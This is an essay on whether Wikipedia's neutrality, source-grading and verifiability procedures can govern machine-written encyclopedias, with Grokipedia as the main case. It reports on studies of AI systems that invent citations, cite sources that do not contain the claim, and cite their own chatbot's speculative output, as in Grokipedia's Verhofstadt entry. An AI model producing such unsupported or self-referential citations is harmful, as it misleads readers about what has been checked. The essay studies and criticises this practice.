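# Can Wikipedia's neutrality procedures govern machine-written reference works?

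## What Wikipedia's neutrality rule asks for and how machine-written reference works are made

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write, with more than 300 language editions. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) puts Wikipedia's traffic at over 15 billion article views a month. Four of the paper's five authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and no editor-in-chief approves the text. Articles on abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict nevertheless stay readable and roughly fair, because the volunteers have developed written policies and procedures for handling disagreement.

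Since October 2025, Wikipedia has had a large rival, Grokipedia, written by a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text and generates prose. Whether Wikipedia's neutrality procedures can work on such text depends first on what they require.

### The neutrality policy

Wikipedia's central rule for contested subjects is the neutral point of view (NPOV), which requires articles to describe the significant published views fairly, in proportion and without taking sides. An article on capitalism may present the argument that laissez-faire is the best social system, and name who makes it, but may not endorse it.

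NPOV's due weight rule gives a view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out modern belief in a flat Earth, though that belief has its own article. Two companion policies limit what editors may write. Verifiability means that readers must be able to check a statement against a published reliable source, so an editor who saw a minister fall down the steps of parliament cannot report it until a newspaper does. Wikipedia also forbids original research, meaning any claim or conclusion that no published source states. An editor who finds rising rents in one report and rising immigration in another may not write that one caused the other unless a published source draws the link.

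Wikipedia's neutrality rule asks for impartial summaries rather than impartial content, as Johnson and colleagues put it. When two camps disagree, editors describe the dispute and who holds each position, without looking for a middle one. They judge a view's prominence by its coverage in reliable sources, not by its popularity among the public or among themselves. Accuracy is not enough for a view to be included, so an editor who can prove a theory that nobody yet believes has to publish the proof elsewhere and wait for reliable sources to discuss it.

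Giving a fringe view equal space breaks Wikipedia's neutrality rule. For example, a sentence might report that Simon Wiesenthal described the Holocaust as a programme to exterminate the Jews and that David Irving disputes this. The sentence is accurate and easy to source, but naming one person on each side makes the finding of nearly every historian look like a dispute between two men. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, offered a rough test in a 2003 mailing-list post. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference texts, and if a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent adherents. Under his test, a view with only a tiny following does not belong in Wikipedia, true or not, except perhaps in a side article. Presenting a settled fact as an opinion also breaks the rule, as in "Scientists believe that the Earth is round."

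An article can thus be thoroughly unflattering and still comply, if its sources are unflattering. Editors may also use biased sources. A government's website, for example, is one-sided but a good authority on that government's position. The policy therefore depends heavily on the choice of sources, which editors manage partly through source tiers, the reliability grades they give to frequently discussed outlets. This choice is also where the policy is most open to attack. If the pool of "reliable" sources leans one way, a faithful summary will lean too, and nothing in the due weight rule corrects for it. This objection stands even though Elon Musk's version of it, that Wikipedia extends "legacy media propaganda", is crude.

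Johnson and colleagues divide NPOV into tone and due weight, and note that due weight is often much harder to assess. A reader can spot a loaded adjective from the page alone, but needs to know the economics literature, or have some other baseline for comparison, to see that an article gives a minority school of economists twice the space it deserves.

### Where the rule came from

The early version of the rule set a somewhat different test. Wales and Sanger, in *NeutralPointOfView*, a page from the site's first year, asked for writing "agreeable to essentially rational people who may differ on particular points". Wales wrote the text, and Larry Sanger, the other co-founder, added a note of agreement that pointed to a similar policy at Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor. Supporters and opponents of an idea should both be able to accept the description of it. Wales conceded that ideologues would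 never accept anything but their own case, and so left them out of account. The practical advice was to write about what people believe instead of what is so, on the grounds that what people believe is itself a matter of objective fact. (The laissez-faire example above is Wales's, who mentioned in passing that the view was also Wales's own.)

The 2001 test was whether opponents could agree on the text, so applying it takes people who disagree. The present policy instead requires articles to represent views in proportion to their prominence in the sources. In principle, one careful reader with a very good library could apply this test, and so could a program.

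### Consensus, talk pages and revision history

Wikipedia's editors settle disagreements by consensus, which they judge by the strength of policy-based arguments rather than by counting votes. Ten editors who merely dislike a paragraph should lose to two who show that good sources support it. In harder cases, an editor who took no part reads the discussion and writes a closing summary. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions gives that editor some discretion in judging the discussion but none in judging the outcome, and editors call a closing that reflects the closer's personal preference a supervote. Requests for comment and an elected arbitration committee exist for disputes that ordinary discussion cannot end. The one formal limit on consensus is that editors cannot agree to set NPOV aside. However, they decide by consensus what NPOV requires in a given article, so in practice it is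 hard to separate the rule from the people who apply it.

Most of this argument happens on talk pages. Each article has a public one where editors propose wording, object to it and cite policy. Old threads go into an archive, so a newcomer who wants to reopen the question of what to call a war can read why earlier editors chose the name they did. A suspicious reader can also read what the losing side said.

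An article's revision history keeps every version, with the time and the account behind each change. Anyone can compare two versions or restore an older one, so bad edits are easy to undo and no single edit has to be neutral. Johnson and colleagues describe neutrality as the cumulative effect of many edits, some of them by people with strong views, which makes it a property of the process over time as much as of any one version.

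### How a machine produces an article

Machine-written reference works come from an automated pipeline that finds sources, drafts the text, checks the draft, approves it for publication and revises it later. Operators differ in the details, and some merge steps, but the jobs are much the same everywhere. Wikipedia has its own procedure for each job.

| Step | What the machine does | Wikipedia's procedure for the same job |
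|---|---|---|
| Find sources | Searches the web or a stored collection and picks what to read | Rules on reliable sources, including source tiers |
| Draft | Writes the article from what it picked and attaches citations | NPOV, due weight and the ban on original research |
| Check | Compares sentences with their citations; an LLM judge, a model that rates text, may score the tone | Verifiability, with any reader free to follow a citation and challenge the sentence |
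| Approve | Applies a fixed score, or a model's verdict, to decide whether the text goes live | Consensus, reached on the talk page where editors disagree |
| Revise | Rewrites when new sources or complaints arrive | Further editing and reverting, recorded in the revision history |

Wikipedia mostly checks edits after publishing them, so an ordinary edit appears at once and stays if nobody objects. A machine-writing pipeline typically checks articles before publishing them, and any problems it misses reach readers without a crowd of other editors to catch them. But a program can check every citation in every article, while volunteers mostly check the articles they care about.

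Language models also draft differently from human editors. An editor with three books open writes from the books, while a model writes from both the documents it has retrieved and what it absorbed in training, and the finished prose doesn't show which sentences came from where. A sentence from the model's memory may well be correct, but it fails Wikipedia's verifiability rule if the citation beside it doesn't support it. If the model combines facts from two sources into a conclusion that neither states, that is original research.

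On Wikipedia, the person who challenges a sentence is usually not the person who wrote it, and on contested subjects the two may hold opposing politics. In a machine pipeline, the same model may draft, check and approve an article, or the operator may use two models trained on much the same text. The checker could then miss the same errors as the drafter, such as giving a view too much or too little weight.

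### Grokipedia

The largest working example of such a pipeline is Grokipedia, which Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025, using its language model Grok to write and edit the entries. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, counted 885,279 entries at launch and copied 883,858 of them within three days. (Triedman does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, but did this study independently of it.) Grokipedia had about 12% as many entries as English Wikipedia had articles, but its selection favoured popular subjects. The matching Wikipedia articles drew roughly 69% of that site's page views in the same month.

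Much of the text came from Wikipedia. About 56% of the copied entries carried a notice that their content came from Wikipedia, whose Creative Commons licence allows reuse with credit. To measure how similar the texts were, Triedman and Mantzarlis split both versions of each article into overlapping chunks of 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), used a model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. Identical passages score 1. Entries with the notice averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia counterparts, and entries without it averaged 0.77. Some entries without the notice were still word-for-word copies, including the one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India, which reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

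A few days after the launch, Musk said that the overlap was deliberate and that the team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. So for a large part of the site, the "find sources" step began with an article that volunteers had already argued over. Measuring the neutrality of those entries partly measures the work of Wikipedia's editors. The rewritten entries are better evidence of what the machine does. Measured by the size of its outline, the median entry without the notice was about 4.6 times longer than Wikipedia's article on the same subject.

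Grokipedia grew quickly, and its status page listed over six million articles by August 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *马斯克的 AI 百科 Grokipedia 已三个多月无更新*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Readers cannot edit the articles, but those who log in can use a form to suggest a correction or a new article, and Grok decides whether to accept it. The whole system stopped updating in April 2026, as Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) reported, and resumed only in September. Triedman and Mantzarlis could not track individual edits and editors as researchers do on Wikipedia. Entries adapted from Wikipedia show a log of Grok's changes to the original text, but the others had none at launch.

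### English Wikipedia's rule against machine drafting

Under English Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, editors may not use an LLM to generate or rewrite article content. They accepted the rule on 20 March 2026, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, which also reported a complaint that administrative reports about LLM text were overwhelming editors. The count was 44 to 2 in favour, although some press accounts give 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions more than 40 participants and overwhelming support. Wikipedia decides by consensus rather than by counting votes, so the exact figure matters little.

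The rule replaced a weaker one that editors adopted on 24 November 2025, which only told them not to generate new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). Adair writes that many regarded the earlier rule as a placeholder, and the March version also covers existing articles.

The guideline allows editors to use language models in two ways. They may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after review, so long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, but only if they are fluent enough to do so responsibly, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*. Wikipedia's page on large language models, an explanatory essay, describes the rule as a "near-blanket ban" and argues that copyediting and translation hardly count as exceptions. Under the guideline, writing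 like a chatbot is not enough on its own to justify sanctions. But under Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once editors have established that a user has a history of AI use, others may revert a series of that user's edits without reviewing them one by one.

The stated reason for the ban is that LLM text "often violates" the core content policies. According to the guideline, even light copyediting by a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it. This judgment deserves weight because it comes from people who clean up such text. But they mostly saw text that individual contributors had pasted in, often with little checking, and their complaint was partly about workload. A pipeline with a serious checking step might do better, but the vote is poor evidence either way.

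Wikipedia's neutrality could come from its written rules or from the people applying them. The rules are public, and any company can put the full text of NPOV, due weight and verifiability into a model's instructions. If articles end up neutral because their authors follow those rules, a model that follows them well should produce articles about as neutral as Wikipedia's, and relying on volunteers is an inefficient way to get there. But perhaps articles become neutral because editors who distrust one another read one another's citations and tone down one another's wording, and the policies mainly give them a common language to argue in. In that case, a better model with the same instructions could still fall short.

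## Ranking sources by reliability

Due weight gives each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, so somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors do this one dispute at a time and record the results in *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a list that gives each frequently discussed outlet a grade, a short summary and links to the arguments behind the grade. A program can easily look up these grades, but most of the sources that an encyclopedia cites have none.

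### How a source gets its grade

Grading starts when editors disagree about citing an outlet and somebody takes the question to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum where editors argue about whether a publication checks its facts and corrects its errors. An outlet normally qualifies for the list after two significant discussions, or after one uninterrupted request for comment at the noticeboard. To count as significant, a discussion needs only two people commenting on the outlet's reliability if the thread's heading names the outlet, and three if it doesn't.

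Any editor may then write the entry, but only as a summary of past discussions. The closing statement of a request for comment stands until a newer request overturns it. After four calendar years without a noticeboard discussion, editors mark the entry as stale, though the old grade still applies unless they have reason to think something has changed.

Editors sometimes reverse a source's grade. In 2019 they agreed to deprecate a batch of outlets associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and the broadcaster 112 Ukraine went onto the blacklist with them. The following year somebody pointed out that nobody had discussed 112 Ukraine specifically. Editors then discussed it, rated it "generally unreliable" and undid the blacklisting. They called Fox News biased but generally reliable in 2010, withdrew that grade for politics and science in 2020, and by 2024 rated it generally unreliable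 on those subjects.

### The five grades

| Grade | What editors concluded | What an editor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The outlet is reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise | Cite it normally, with extra care over opinion pieces, exceptional claims and unfamiliar subjects |
| No consensus | Editors disagreed, or found the outlet reliable only in some circumstances | Decide case by case |
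| Generally unreliable | The outlet is questionable in most cases, often because it has no editorial team or publishes whatever users post | Avoid it outside exceptional circumstances, and never use it for information about a living person |
| Deprecated | A request for comment ended in agreement to deprecate the outlet | Use it only for uncontroversial statements about itself, and preferably not even then |
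| Blacklisted | People persistently abused the site's links, usually by spamming them | Nothing, because the software rejects the link unless somebody has whitelisted it |

Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), treat the first three grades as dependent on context and the last two as ruling a source out everywhere. This is nearly right, but a deprecated outlet can still be used to describe itself. The "no consensus" grade depends most on context. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources further classification page, editors group outlets under this grade because they all call for the same extra care, not because they are equally good.

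The five grades do not form a single scale either. Blacklisting is mainly a defence against spam, and Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes it as separate from deprecation. A program that scored the grades from five down to one would therefore treat spam as the worst kind of inaccuracy.

### Why studies disagree about the length of the list

Baigutanova and colleagues counted 356 domains on Wikipedia's perennial sources list in September 2021, of which 18 were blacklisted. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, collected 569 blacklisted domains on 30 March 2023. The domain counts for their five grades add up to 1,193, but elsewhere they give the total as 1,156. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, also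 give 1,156, for May 2023. Triedman and Mantzarlis put the total at 880 in late 2025.

The thirtyfold increase in blacklisted sites over 18 months probably comes from a difference in what was counted. Editors added entries over those years, but they could hardly have added that many through noticeboard arguments. The list has one row per outlet or owner, and one row can cover many web domains. The row for Advameg, a company that runs content farms, covers about 45. An outlet can also have two rows with different grades, so adding up the grades counts its domain twice, which may be why D'Ignazi and colleagues have two totals. A firm that copies the list has to make the same choices about rows and domains. If it takes only the main web address from each row, it will let through dozens of sites that editors have blocked.

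### Using the list as a filter

In a machine-writing pipeline, the list belongs between the search step and the drafting step. Written out as a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Identify the publisher, which may not be the website. An Agence France-Presse story gets the agency's grade wherever it appears, and a CNN report on YouTube gets CNN's.
2. Look up the publisher together with the subject and the date. Some outlets have different grades for different topics or periods.
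3. Apply the grade. Drop blacklisted links. Drop deprecated and generally unreliable outlets unless one of the narrow exceptions applies, and read the entry's summary for "no consensus" outlets.
4. Test whether the source fits this particular claim. A good newspaper may be a poor authority on philosophy, and its opinion pages are only as reliable as the person writing. Claims about medicine or living people need the strongest sources, while a dull fact can rest on a light one.
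5. If the publisher has no entry, search the noticeboard's archives, then try a longer list with a weaker standard of proof, such as Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide. If that fails too, judge the outlet on its fact-checking, its corrections and its editorial staff, or send the question to a person.
6. Store the grade, the reason and the date, so that a later change in the list triggers a second look.

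Suppose a pipeline finds a report on Turkish foreign policy from Anadolu Agency, Turkey's state news service. The list has two rows for the agency. Editors reached no consensus on its general coverage, but they consider it generally unreliable on controversial topics and international politics. A lookup that stopped at the first row would let the report through.

Studies of source quality usually judge a source only by its domain name, which misses differences between sources on the same site. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) instead used a language model to classify each citation from the full reference. The model classed 517 of 584 citations to the opinion sections of six large news sites as opinion or advocacy, while a domain lookup would have classed them all as news. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in the sample led to books on Google Books or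 the Internet Archive, and a book's reliability cannot be judged from the site that hosts it.

The fifth step matters because an outlet's absence from the list doesn't show whether it is reliable. Editors may never have discussed it because it is obviously excellent, obviously terrible, or covers a niche that nobody has argued about. A pipeline that blocks every unlisted site loses most specialist journals, but admitting them all leaves hardly any filter. A source that passes all six steps may still not support the sentence it is cited for, so that needs a separate check.

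### How much of a citation list the grades cover

Triedman and Mantzarlis provide the numbers for an estimate. They matched articles with identical titles in their October 2025 copy of Grokipedia and a copy of English Wikipedia from the same days. They then extracted the citations from both and looked up each cited domain on Wikipedia's perennial sources list.

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
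|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | 84.4% | 86.8% |

The last row slightly overstates the gap in the list, because the published shares leave out the "deprecated" and "no consensus" grades. In a preview of the results for the publication Indicator, Mantzarlis put generally unreliable, blacklisted and deprecated sources together at 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations, so deprecated sources account for about half a percentage point of that. Even a generous guess for the "no consensus" share would leave most citations on both sites ungraded, because the list covers outlets that people dispute and encyclopedias mostly cite other sources.

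### What Grokipedia cites

Among the minority of sources graded for reliability, Grokipedia's are worse by Wikipedia's standards. Its share of citations to generally reliable outlets is 39% lower than Wikipedia's, and its share to generally unreliable ones is 86% higher. The gap is widest in articles without a Creative Commons notice, which resemble their Wikipedia versions less. Of these articles, 11.7% cite at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the Wikipedia versions. On subjects that Wikipedia classes as controversial, 93% of Grokipedia's articles lack the notice, compared with about 44% of all its articles.

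Figures for articles with "at least one bad source" need careful reading because Grokipedia's articles are longer and cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Across the whole site, articles citing a blacklisted source are nine times as common on Grokipedia, but the share of citations going to such sources is less than four times as high. The share of citations is the fairer comparison. Even on Wikipedia, 53% of controversial articles cite a generally unreliable source, against 85% on Grokipedia, according to Mantzarlis's figures, which DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*.

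A critic could object that the study judges Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own rules, and that its lead author, Triedman, works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which also supplied the Wikipedia copy. Triedman and Mantzarlis partly answer the first objection by also using reliability scores from 0 to 1, which other researchers built by combining several expert ratings of news sites. Domains scoring 0.6 or more make up 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. At the bottom of the scale, Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cites neither. Triedman and Mantzarlis published their data and code, so anyone concerned about Triedman's employer can rerun the comparison.

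In September 2026 Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on heavily edited subjects and sorted their nearly 600,000 citations by type of source. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, while the share of user-generated content, such as forum posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. Grokipedia's articles averaged 258 citations and Wikipedia's 337. An earlier study by Triedman and Mantzarlis, by contrast, found more citations on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains (19, against 2 for Wikipedia).

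Several differences between the studies could explain this. Mehdizadeh and colleagues sampled the most heavily edited subjects, where Wikipedia's referencing is densest, and they counted a scanned scholarly book as scholarship rather than classifying it by the website hosting it. Grokipedia also changed in the eleven months between the two collections. The finding on the user-generated share is more reliable, since both studies found a difference in the same direction. The distinction between news and opinion is much less reliable. The human coders agreed on only 30% of the citations that the two models classified differently.

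### Machine text citing machine text

Among Grokipedia's citations, Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with the Grok chatbot that users of X, Musk's social network, had shared publicly. Another 232 citations pointed to Grok's own account on X. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one of these conversations for a sentence about the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal. The conversation opens with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok's long reply ends by describing the material as partly solid and partly speculative. Speculation doesn't belong in an encyclopedia, and the citation makes it look as though somebody had checked the material.

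Triedman and Mantzarlis use the term "LLM auto-citogenesis" for a machine-written reference work citing its operator's own model. The name comes from a joke in the web comic *xkcd* about Wikipedia errors that journalists repeat and editors then cite as proof. Only about one citation in 40,000 is of this kind, and a rule against citing the operator's own model would remove them all. Wikipedia has a similar rule against citing sites that republish its text, which editors treat as circular sourcing.

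Unlabelled machine text is much harder to catch, because a pipeline can recognise a link to a Grok conversation but cannot easily detect that an ordinary-looking web page came from a model. Wikipedia's editors have handled this by regrading whole outlets. In 2023 they downgraded the technology site CNET after its use of AI-generated articles emerged, and they gave it separate grades for the years before and after. By 31 October 2025, four days after Grokipedia launched, their software filters were warning about or logging attempts to add links to it, according to The Chenab Times (2026). But The Verge's *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia* (2026) reported that other companies' AI chatbots were using Grokipedia as a source in their answers. An error in Grokipedia can therefore reach a reader through another company's product, and if a website repeats the answer, Grok may later find the error there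 and treat it as confirmation.

### Inferring reliability from what editors do

Since the list covers so little, researchers have tried to extend it automatically. D'Ignazi and colleagues reasoned that editors show which sources they trust by what they keep and what they delete. They collected the full edit histories of articles on five subjects (climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and media) in all of Wikipedia's language editions, and computed 52 measures for each cited domain, such as how many articles used it, how long it stayed in them and what kind of user removed it. None of the measures requires reading the text, so the method works in any language. They trained a classifier to separate domains graded reliable on the English list from those graded generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. They tested it by holding out one domain at a time and predicting which group it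 belonged to.

On English articles about climate change, the classifier caught 83% of the unreliable domains, and 83% of the domains it flagged were unreliable. The strongest sign of an unreliable source on that topic was deletion by registered editors rather than anonymous visitors. How long a source survived in articles also mattered. The English models' F1 scores, which combine two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.75 for history to 0.88 for COVID-19. Results were weaker for Wikipedias with fewer active editors, with an average F1 of 0.65 for mid-sized editions. On climate change, the models beat random guessing in only 44% of the smallest editions. Training on many languages together considerably improved results for the small editions.

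One of the classifier's mistakes was to rate ResearchGate, a site where academics upload papers, as reliable, contradicting the list. But editors often link to it for free copies of properly published articles, so the classifier's rating reflected their practice better than the list's did.

The scores probably overstate how well the method works. Since 2018, editors have deleted certain domains because of the list, so a classifier trained on those deletions partly relearns the list from its enforcement. When D'Ignazi and colleagues used only edits from before July 2018, accuracy fell notably, but some signal remained. They could also test only domains that already had a grade, which were about 0.3% of the 376,566 in their data and were the ones people had argued about. Nobody knows how well the classifier works on a local newspaper that no editor has complained about, the kind of source a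 pipeline would need it for.

The method cannot work on a machine-written encyclopedia's own history. On Grokipedia, Grok both adds and removes sources, so a long-lived citation shows only that the model's choices have stayed the same. An operator could train the classifier on Wikipedia's history and apply it elsewhere, but it would depend on human editors to keep supplying evidence, and it fails where the two sites cite different sources. Among domains with an outside reliability score, Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,071 that Grokipedia cites and Wikipedia cites at most once. These domains had a mediocre average score of 0.48, and Wikipedia's current pages contain almost no evidence of how editors treat them.

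### Do the grades carry a slant?

Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder and now one of its harshest critics, wants the site to abolish what he calls its "source blacklists". He argues that political bias explains why editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*. He has also proposed that Wikipedia identify the powerful volunteers who work under pseudonyms, and that it replace single consensus articles with parallel ones that declare their viewpoints. DiResta reports that the congressional Republicans Ted Cruz, James Comer and Nancy Mace want Wikipedia to reveal who sits on its arbitration committee and have pushed to scrap its source rules. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, is not a neutral witness. Grokipedia's entry on DiResta contained false claims about the Observatory's work, and Grok took about two weeks to correct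 them.

The usual defence is that editors grade outlets on their fact-checking, not their opinions. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* gives the example of two writers, one who wishes unicorns were real and one who is glad they aren't. Both can be reliable sources, and both rank above a writer who insists that unicorns exist. Defenders can also point out that editors rate the left-wing site AlterNet as generally unreliable and the conservative *Wall Street Journal* as generally reliable.

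This explains the rule well, but it does not show that editors apply it evenly. A handful of examples on either side proves little, since biased editors could still give low grades to some outlets they favor. A proper test would take outlets with similar records of accuracy, as measured by someone other than Wikipedia, and check whether the right-leaning ones get lower grades. Even then, critics could accuse the independent raters of the same bias, and those raters disagree with Wikipedia's list. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that the credibility ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a popular rating site, match Wikipedia's grades only weakly.

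Sanger's complaint is stronger as an argument about who takes part. Two commenters can be enough to make a discussion count as significant, so a grade may reflect a very small, self-selected group. Editors have made similar complaints in a thread on the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, objecting that the list is too long to use, that some of its discussions are more than ten years old, and that others had only a few participants. The best-known cases draw many more people. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months debating the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, before grading it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected, so the charge of slant does not come only from the American right.

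The complaint that source grades are biased is stronger than the case for dropping them. Without grades, editors would have to argue about the same outlets on every article or count all published views equally, which would let anyone gain prominence by publishing. Grokipedia is roughly what happens when an operator loosens the rules on sources. It cites Stormfront, which is hard to describe as a correction of bias.

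### Copying the list or writing a new one

A company building a machine-written encyclopedia could copy Wikipedia's list of source ratings. It would benefit from several years of editors' debate without having to repeat it, and a publisher unhappy with its rating could read the editors' reasons in the public record. The company would also inherit the list's outdated entries and any bias in its ratings.

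Wikipedia's editors treat the list as a guide that linked discussions can override, but software tends to enforce a copy of it exactly as written. A pipeline that dropped every domain listed as generally unreliable would lose the free copies of journal articles on ResearchGate that human editors sensibly keep.

The English list also suits other languages poorly. Baigutanova and colleagues found separate lists in 12 language editions in May 2023, but editors were actively maintaining only six of them. The Russian list had 60 domains, just 15% of which were also on the English list. The Russian news site lenta.ru is blacklisted on the English Wikipedia but often cited in Russian articles. Some of these differences reflect weak checking in smaller editions, and some reflect real disagreement about which sources to trust. A firm that applies the English grades in every language takes a side in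 that disagreement without examining it.

The firm must also choose between a snapshot, which goes out of date, and a live connection, which lets whoever wins the next argument at the noticeboard influence the firm's articles. A live connection would give lobbyists even more reason to join those arguments.

Writing a new list avoids these problems, but the firm must then justify every grade itself. It would need to publish its criteria, the evidence for each decision and a way for outlets to appeal, and it should test whether outlets with similar accuracy get similar grades whatever their politics. It would also have to deal with its own conflicts of interest. Grokipedia has about 40,000 more citations to X than Wikipedia has, and Musk owns both X and xAI, Grokipedia's publisher. There may be good reasons to cite a politician's posts on X, but xAI has an obvious commercial motive to find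 them reliable. A firm that publishes no list still ranks sources, because its search system returns some pages and not others, and outsiders can only guess at the ranking by counting citations.

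## Checking that the cited source supports the sentence

An encyclopedia can cite excellent sources and still misreport them, so verifiability only works if somebody reads the sources. Checking citations is the Wikipedia neutrality procedure that translates best to a machine, because each claim can be checked against its source. Two people who strongly disagree about abortion can usually agree on whether a page contains a particular statement.

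### Three ways for a citation to fail

Sometimes the cited source does not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten commercial systems, including research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses did not open, depending on the system. Rao and colleagues counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that test the systems invented 3% to 13% of their addresses, though a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. This problem is close to solved. When three models could use a tool to test links and then correct their own answers, fewer than 1% of each model's links were dead.

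More often, the source is real but does not contain the claim. Wiki Education, a non-profit that brings in about 19% of English Wikipedia's new active editors, used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to check the 3,078 new articles its participants had written since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, which Wiki Education published in January 2026, reports that only 7% of these articles had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because plausible sentences cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

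Newcomers had pasted these articles from chatbots, so the figures reflect careless use more than a pipeline with its own checks. Wiki Education also gave no failure rate for the other 2,900 articles, so there is no human baseline for comparison. But the review shows that this kind of error is hard to spot, since most of the edits that staff later reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) groups the evidence that people cite when they flag Wikipedia text as AI-written under the text's style, its content, its author and a general feeling about it. Such clues can identify a suspicious article, but someone still has to open the sources to check that they support the text.

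Original research is harder to catch because every citation may be accurate. Suppose an article states that a town closed its police station and that burglaries rose as a result, citing council minutes for the closure and crime statistics for the rise. Both citations are accurate, but no source supports "as a result". In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found this problem in articles written by STORM, a program they built at Stanford. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors reviewed the articles, and when they marked one down for verifiability, the cause was typically an unverifiable connection between two facts, or between a fact and the topic.

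### Running the check

An automated check splits the article into claims, fetches the passage each claim cites, judges whether it supports the claim, and then repairs or deletes the claims that fail. Each step introduces its own errors.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose meaning. "He resigned that year" can't be checked on its own, so the program has to fill in the name and the year, and it may get them wrong. If it cuts the burglary sentence into "the station closed" and "burglaries rose", both claims pass and the unsupported link between them goes unchecked. The program must also work out which citation belongs to which claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often mean that, but when they don't, the checker tests a source against a sentence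 the writer didn't take from it.

Fetching fails because programs cannot open many pages. In Rao and colleagues' correction experiment, paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and ambiguous responses left 10% to 20% of links undecided. Of 600 such links opened in a real browser, 89% led to live pages or to real pages that blocked access. The pages that explicitly refused access came mostly from academic sites such as ScienceDirect and ResearchGate. A pipeline that deletes whatever it cannot check will therefore delete a lot of scholarship and keep the pages that are free to read, which undoes much of the benefit of ranking sources.

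Cited pages also change. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, avoided this problem by checking claims against the text the system had read while drafting. That is a fair test of the system, but a reader who follows the link a year later may find different text. An encyclopedia would have to keep the stored copy and recheck the live page from time to time.

Another language model usually judges whether the source supports the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues had a model and graduate students sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations". The model matched the students' final verdict on 76% of them. Agreement on a yes-or-no question about support would be at least as high, since some of the mismatches were only about the type of error. The students' agreement with each other, before a third person settled their differences,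 was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's agreement with the settled verdicts was 0.62.

Hirsch and colleagues' judge pools all the passages behind a sentence and checks whether together they support it. This is sensible for most sentences, but it can let original research through, because a conclusion that follows only from combining two sources will pass. To enforce Wikipedia's rule, the judge would also have to check whether any one source states the connection. This extra check need not cost much, since small models built for the purpose match large ones on support checks at a fraction of the price, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026).

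Human fact-checkers misjudge claims too. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that Grokipedia's sourcing was error-prone where its entries departed from Wikipedia's. Mike Caulfield then ran one of the disputed claims through Deep Background, an AI prompt that searches for an answer and tests it in a second round. The second round raised the possibility that PolitiFact had confused the order of presentation at a ceremony, which Grokipedia's claim described, with the order of announcement, which was different.

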